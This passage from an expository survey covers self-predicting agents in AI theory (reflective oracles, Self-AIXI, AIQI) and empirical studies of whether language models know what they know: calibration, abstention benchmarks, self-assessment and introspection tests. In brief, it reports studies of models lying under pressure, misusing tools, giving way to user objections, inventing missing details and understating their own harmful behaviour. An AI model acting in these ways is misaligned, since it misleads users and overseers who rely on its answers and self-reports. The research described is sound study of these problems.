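Suppose the water-tank program has an indicator light that comes on exactly when it opens the valve. AIXI gives the hypothesis "the light copies the valve" a fixed starting weight, so it makes few errors about the light whatever it does with the valve. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can do much worse. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the light's behaviour falls towards 0 as the sequence continues, so its total error has no limit. This can happen because joint AIXI also weights its hypotheses by how well they predict its actions, so a hypothesis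 that predicts the actions well can gain weight while being wrong about the light.

The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, in a sequence that no program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's choices also fall outside its own class of hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything about them. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

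Wyeth and Hutter also give a partial remedy. Some programs stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 100%. If a designer rescales them to total 100% at every step, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

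### An oracle that can toss a coin

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", where T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

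A program M can query an oracle about whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| M's probability of outputting 1 | The oracle's answer | What M outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | yes | always 0 |
| Exactly 50% | yes or no, possibly at random | 0 after a yes, 1 after a no |
| Below 50% | no | always 1 |

The first and last rows are contradictory. The middle row is consistent if the oracle returns yes exactly half the time. If M's query used 30% instead, the oracle would have to return yes 70% of the time, and M would output 1 with probability 30%, the same probability that the 30% sentence has under the reflection principle.

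A program can use the oracle to estimate any such probability to any desired precision. Each question can halve the range of possible values, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. But no finite number of questions reveals the exact value. Fallenstein et al. used a fixed-point argument to prove that an oracle can answer consistently about all programs at once.

Some programs run forever without giving an answer. Suppose T outputs 1 in 30% of runs and 0 in 50%, and never finishes in the other 20%. The oracle then answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 30% and 50%. Every program with access to the oracle therefore gets a full set of probabilities, and one of these programs gives every hypothesis in the class at least its proper weight, so the ideal predictor belongs to the class it predicts.

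The same is true of an agent that chooses the best action. Estimating the value of each action is not enough, because no estimate, however precise, can establish that two values are exactly equal. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve this with another question to the oracle. If actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

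(1 + V(a) − V(b)) / 2

and asks whether this is greater than 50%. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 60%, so the oracle says yes and the agent chooses a. If the values are equal, the oracle may say either, and both actions are equally good.

Kusum shows that a predictor of this kind also learns patterns like the indicator light's, which joint AIXI can miss. The proof compares the predictor with the hypothesis that the light copies the valve and everything else follows the predictor's forecasts. The ordinary Solomonoff method cannot rely on such a hypothesis, because the method's own forecasts are too hard to compute. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's class of hypotheses includes this one. The hypothesis predicts the valve exactly as well as the predictor, so it can outperform the predictor only on the light. If the hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,000, the predictor can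 give the light's actual state a probability of 50% or less at most nine times, whoever controls the valve.

### Players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player lists the strategies the other might use and plays the best response to what they expect. The first player's response may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, his expectations change, and his new best response may be missing from the first player's list. Adding strategies one at a time may never produce lists that include the strategies both players actually use.

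Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For two decades, theorists knew only small sets of strategies that met the grain-of-truth condition. Wyeth and colleagues construct a large one containing every strategy that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies, as well as best responses to suitable beliefs about the whole set.

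Their first convergence theorem covers a computable game that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move and always chooses the action that is best given her beliefs. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing heads about half the time. They never have to randomise to act on their beliefs. When heads and tails look equally good, the oracle makes the choice.

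A player who does not know the game and always acts on its current beliefs may never learn the game, because it may believe that experimenting is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They prove that, for any chosen margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of a best response approaches 1 over time.

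### Uncertainty about one's own strategy

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own strategy as well as its environment. It learns about its strategy by observing its own actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't have to plan its whole future.

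Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as an agent that plans everything, but they relied on two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include the strategy it actually follows. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can guarantee this. The second is, roughly, that relying on its self-predictions does not worsen its results much more after an unusual action than after the actions it normally takes. Wyeth and colleagues leave this assumption unproved, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it can fail.

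Suppose the water-tank program earns 1 point a day with an old pump. A new pump would earn 2 points a day, but only if the program opened a valve the day after switching. The program predicts that it would leave the valve shut, so it sees no benefit in switching and keeps the old pump. If it did switch, it would see that opening the valve earns more points, and would open it. Its prediction about itself is wrong, but because it never switches, it never gets the evidence that would correct it. A grain of truth does not prevent this, since it guarantees accurate predictions only about what happens when the agent follows its actual strategy.

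Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead could still fail when the chain of actions is longer. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can fail to reach the best response to their own beliefs, even when those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The problem disappears if the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes.

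*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. It predicts its future reward after each possible action and usually chooses the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a small fixed rate. Its predictions are still self-referential, because future reward depends on what the agent will do. AIQI therefore also needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can again supply. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. They extend the method to Self-AIXI without assuming anything about unusual actions. Random actions would sooner or later start the new pump, so exploration probably lets AIQI avoid the trap.

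### When an action is evidence about the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, while Meulemans and colleagues' agent combines them. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's own action can be evidence about everything else.

This changes how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent. With the same scores as in the FairBot example, an agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will make the same choice expects the following:

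- cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- defecting: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

The agent therefore cooperates, and would do so whenever it put the chance of a matching choice above 75%. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always expects to gain 1 point by defecting. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is rational when an agent's action does not cause the other player's choice. Meulemans and colleagues defend the calculation that favors cooperation, arguing that an agent inside the world should not ignore what its choice reveals about similar agents.

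Their main theorem on prediction assumes that the agent gives positive probability to the real universe, including itself. Under this assumption, the agent's forecasts of its observations and actions converge to the true probabilities. Their paper gives two ways to satisfy the assumption. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own forecasts. The new oracle ignores runs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle assigns them an arbitrary result. But the new oracle requires all agents to start with the same prior and lets them ask only a limited number of questions before each action.

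Treating actions as evidence can also make an agent more rigid, because it may believe that any departure from its routine would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic strategy and environment, some starting beliefs make that strategy look best. An agent with such beliefs never departs from the strategy, so it never finds out whether they are true.

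### What the oracle assumes

No program can serve as a reflective oracle. The nearest substitute is a program that gives provisional answers and keeps revising them. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that, for some reflective oracles, such a program's answers eventually settle on the right values. But nobody can tell in general when they have settled, so the water-tank program could not rely on the answers it has today. Wyeth and Hutter still consider this convergence an advantage over AIXI, for which nobody has proved a comparable result.

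The oracle also immediately provides answers that a real agent would have to compute. These agents can be uncertain about which universe they live in and which strategy they follow, but not about the result of an unfinished calculation. A logical inductor can be uncertain about such a result, but the water-tank program must also use its limited computing time to predict a process that includes its own computing.

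Agents that predict each other must also share one oracle, because two reflective oracles can give different answers about ties and unfinished runs. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for separate players. It is more reasonable for a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict itself and its environment.

Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in neural networks that predict both observations and their own actions. They expect any such approximation to lack a true grain of truth, and they do not know how much accuracy the approximation would lose. They also leave open how an agent inside the world it predicts could safely modify itself.

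## How far language models track what they know

Researchers have to test whether a language model can tell what it knows, because no theorem guarantees that it can. In an influential 2022 study, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models estimate the probability that an answer they had already given was right, and the probability that they knew the answer to a question they had not yet tried. With a suitable prompt, larger models gave better calibrated estimates.

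A developer can often correct a model's calibration from outside the model, but it is much harder to fix poor discrimination, meaning a failure to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

### Confident wrong answers

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, on medical questions. Qwen was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. It was equally confident on 55% of the Arabic questions, and 52% of those answers were right. Dividing Qwen's internal scores by a constant (about 9 for English and 11 for Arabic) before converting them to probabilities removed most of the calibration error. This correction generally lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. It also removed most of the error for Jais, even though that model's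 Arabic answers were only about seven percentage points better than chance.

A model with better calibration may still be worse at recognising its strengths. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B had better calibration and discrimination on individual questions than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but the larger model's confidence was a worse guide to which tasks it did well on.

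A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers either as the model's own reply or as the user's. The models were consistently more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's but reached 60% when they were presented as the model's. Some of a model's confidence is therefore unrelated to the evidence for the answer.

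### How often current models admit ignorance

The company Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with the AA-Omniscience benchmark. A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores 0, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) found in November that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67 points out of 100, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

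The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores. The figures for the two earlier versions of Fable come from a comparison that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

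Fable 5.1 gave more answers than Fable 5, but the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out. Anthropic reports a similar result for another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. In both cases the model answered more often without becoming better at choosing which questions to answer. Fable 5.2 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions by then. Much of that gain must come from knowing more facts, since a model cannot increase its number of right answers by declining to answer.

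Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate works out to a little over half for Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests it was better at telling what it knew from what it didn't. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would probably have lost some right answers too.

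Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't prove self-knowledge, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%. Carbon's net score at this setting is at most 64, because three versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top places. Since Carbon gave so few wrong answers, that score means it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about a third. If it had a better than even chance of getting some of those right, it was too cautious for this scoring rule.

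### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

A factual quiz tests only one reason to abstain, which is not knowing the fact. A model may know all the relevant medicine and still be unable to say how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, if the question omits the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential information, some assume something false, and others have no agreed answer or depend on recent events. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, and kept the original problems to check that models did not decline everything.

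One study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the dataset. Model size hardly mattered, as versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little, but grading errors can't explain the wide range across datasets.

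A system that decides to abstain must also identify what is missing, because that determines its next step. It should ask the user if the question is ambiguous, and search or delegate if it lacks a fact. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions that tests whether models can tell these cases apart. All 18 leading models tested had trouble doing so reliably, and models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved two small Qwen models at this task without reducing their accuracy.

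An earlier experiment points to a similar confusion. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, asked five models from 2024 to write some tasks they could do and others they could not. Each model then attempted 800 of its own tasks and could reject any it found infeasible, giving a reason. Even the best models agreed with their earlier judgement only 80% of the time. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a task for a different kind of reason from the one it had first given, and in half of these cases it confused missing context with a limit on its own abilities. The agreement rate measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that was wrong about its abilities in the same way both times would score 100%.

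### What training for reasoning does

Training a model to reason step by step can make it less likely to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for reasoning with the versions they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their training. They often invented the missing details, or expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

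*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. One explanation is that their training often rewards only a correct final answer, so, like right-or-wrong grading, it never rewards abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked the Tülu 3 family of models through its training stages and found that the stage with this kind of reward reduced abstention.

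In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with a common training method, in which a model writes many solutions and then trains on those that reached the right answer. Because it trains only on successful reasoning, the model becomes more accurate but also overconfident. EpiCaR trains the model to judge its solutions as well as to produce them. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, this improved both accuracy and calibration compared with standard methods, particularly for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Better reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Weighting 10 solutions by the model's confidence also worked as well as taking a majority vote among 30 solutions from a model trained in the usual way.

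### Training a model to judge its own ability

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Without this training, the models greatly overestimated their abilities. Two Qwen models chose to attempt all 722 problems in a programming test, although their single-attempt success rates were only 56% and 68%.

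The training used each model's own record:

1. The model attempted every problem five times. The researchers labelled a mathematics problem "solve" if at least one attempt was right and "delegate" otherwise. For multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier, they required three right answers.
2. The model then learned to predict the label from the problem alone.
3. After training, the model attempted a set of test problems five times, and the researchers compared its decisions with these new results instead of its old record.

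The last step is necessary because the model uses the same parameters to solve the problems and to judge whether it can solve them. Suppose a model can solve 60 problems out of 100 and learns to recognise exactly those 60. If the training leaves it able to solve only 10 of them, it will be wrong about the other 50, but a test that used labels from before the training would still score its judgements as perfect.

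Models given supervised training to imitate the bare labels kept, on average, only 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science. The table gives the mathematics results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The self-assessment score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising problems the model can solve and recognising those it cannot.

| Training | Self-assessment score | Problem-solving performance kept |
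|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 100% |
| Imitate the label | 0.40 | 10.5% |
| Imitate the label with an explanation by the model | 0.68 | 91.9% |
| Imitate the label with an explanation by a stronger model | 0.69 | 73.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 98.8% |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision, then gains a point if the decision matches the label and loses one otherwise. A penalty also discourages large changes from the original model. Averaged over all six models, the training fully preserved problem-solving performance. A model could still have gained some abilities and lost others, so Yang and colleagues also checked individual problems. After training, 4.5% of the labels had changed, slightly fewer than the 5.4% expected by chance from an unchanged model.

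Preserving performance does not explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage, since some gentler forms of supervised training also preserved it but produced worse self-assessments. One supervised version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it was worse at identifying which problems those were, and only 79% of its individual decisions were right, compared with 88% with reinforcement learning.

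A designer can train a separate probe on the solver's internal activity without changing the solver. In one comparison on mathematics, the probe scored about 0.70 and reinforcement learning scored 0.84. Reinforcement learning produced the better judge, but a designer who uses it has to measure the model's abilities again whenever training changes the model.

A model could also do well by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. The Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success at 0.22 to 0.32 when the researchers controlled for OLMoE's success, and with OLMoE's success at below 0.1 when they controlled for the Qwen models' own. This is good evidence that the Qwen models learned something beyond general difficulty. It doesn't show that they learned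 it by examining themselves, because another model trained on the same labels might have learned to predict their successes equally well.

The decisions are useful whatever their source. When Qwen3-1.7B chose which mathematics problems to delegate to a much larger model, accuracy rose from 60% to 73%, compared with 65% when the same number of problems were delegated at random. The researchers also used the trained model's judgements to help select medical questions for further training. Qwen3-4B reached about 57% accuracy after training on the selected 5% of the questions, against 48% after training on all of them. The same kind of judgement can therefore guide both delegation and learning, although here the researchers, not the model, applied it to the choice of training data.

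### Signals for familiar names

Experiments on a model's internal activity give more direct evidence about what it uses when it declines to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into many simpler features. They found some features that respond when the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, and others that respond when it does not.

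The researchers then altered these signals. Strengthening the feature for unknown names could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, while strengthening the one for known names could make it invent facts about people it didn't know. The researchers had found the features in a base model, which had only learned to predict text, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model built from it. Later training seems to have taught the model to act on a distinction it already made. The features work partly by disrupting attention heads, the model components that normally carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins.

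In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the model a question. If the question contains a familiar name, "known answer" features suppress this default, and the model answers. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

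This resembles the lookup program that prints "I don't know" unless it finds an entry, and it has a similar weakness. The signal registers whether a name is familiar, but the model may recognise a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic attributed the error to the familiar name suppressing the default "I don't know" even though the model did not know the specific fact.

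In both studies, changing an internal signal changed whether the model answered, and Kumaran and colleagues found the same effect when they altered a model's confidence. Whether a model abstains therefore depends partly on internal signals that vary with its knowledge, and not only on how the question is worded. But a model might use these signals to decide whether to answer a question without using them to describe itself.

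### Self-description without self-knowledge

A person can predict her own behaviour by introspection or by asking what people like her usually do. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues proposed a way to tell these apart in language models. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions and a second model to predict the first model's responses, using the same record of the first model's behaviour for both. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even when the second model was more capable in general. This suggested that the first model had access to information the record did not contain, but the advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

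In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) looked for such an advantage in more realistic behaviour. They tested 12 models from six laboratories on nine kinds of behaviour, including lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. For example, each model had to predict the school and university subjects in which it would most often give way to an objection. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the model's measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

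| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI systems in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI systems in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than either, with a correlation of 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of its behaviour in other situations, which raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside model given the same record reached 0.28. Leading models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were better at predicting how AI systems behave, but no better at identifying what was particular to their own behaviour.

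The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. Models predicted that their own rates of harmful behaviours would be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI systems in general.

These results need not conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose models learned to recognise problems that they in particular could solve, because Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over whole subjects or situations. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in ability measured this way was specific to one model, which left little individual ability for a model to know about. A failure to predict behaviour in customer-service tasks is stronger evidence of limited self-knowledge, because up to 97% of the variation there was specific to the model. However, the models saw only the opening of each conversation.

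Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some of their predictions about the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The difficulty that Yang and colleagues found with ability therefore also applies to behaviour.

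### Detecting an inserted thought

A researcher who controls a model's internal state can directly check the model's reports about that state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced such a test in 2025, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

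Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept correctly. Noticing the injection is more impressive than naming the concept, because adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread. The model reported an injection immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one. Lindsey warns that other details of its reports, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishments.

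*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on open models with up to 500 concepts. With the standard prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected a modest share of the injections and never reported one when there was none. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect something in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its claims were no evidence of an injection.

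To find when the ability arises, the paper tested another model, OLMo, after each stage of its training. The ability was absent after supervised training and first appeared after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other. In Gemma, the paper traced detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress a default reply of "No". This is much like the mechanism Anthropic found for questions about unfamiliar names, where recognizing a name suppresses a default refusal.

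Two results suggest that a push towards saying "Yes" doesn't fully explain why a model reports detecting some injected patterns. Reversing a pattern that encourages "Yes" should discourage it, but for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two patterns and the reverse of that difference. Exchanging the part of a pattern most closely linked to detection also changed the detection rate without fully reversing it.

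Models that passed the injection test may have detected only that something was unusual, without knowing that it lay in their own processing. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes work by critics who compared changes to a model's internal activity with matched changes to its input. Models that passed the test could not reliably tell the two apart. The pilot is in a similar position if she notices that a calculation looks odd but cannot tell whether the fault is in the dials or in her own reasoning.

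A general anomaly detector could still be useful, but it may not detect unfamiliarity with a subject. None of these tests manipulates the model's representation of what it doesn't know. A closer test would alter the internal signal that marks a name as familiar, then ask the model how much it knows about that person, as well as checking whether it answers a question. If the model's description changed with the signal, its report would depend on the same signal as its decision whether to answer.

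A model's answers can also leave out information it has. *Latent Introspection* found that Qwen-32B usually denied noticing an injection, although the probabilities it gave to possible replies shifted when one was present. In Gemma, weakening the tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 11% to 64% of injections, while false reports rose from 0% to 7%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without increasing false reports. The paper suggests that training models to deny having thoughts or internal states also teaches them to deny disturbances they have detected.
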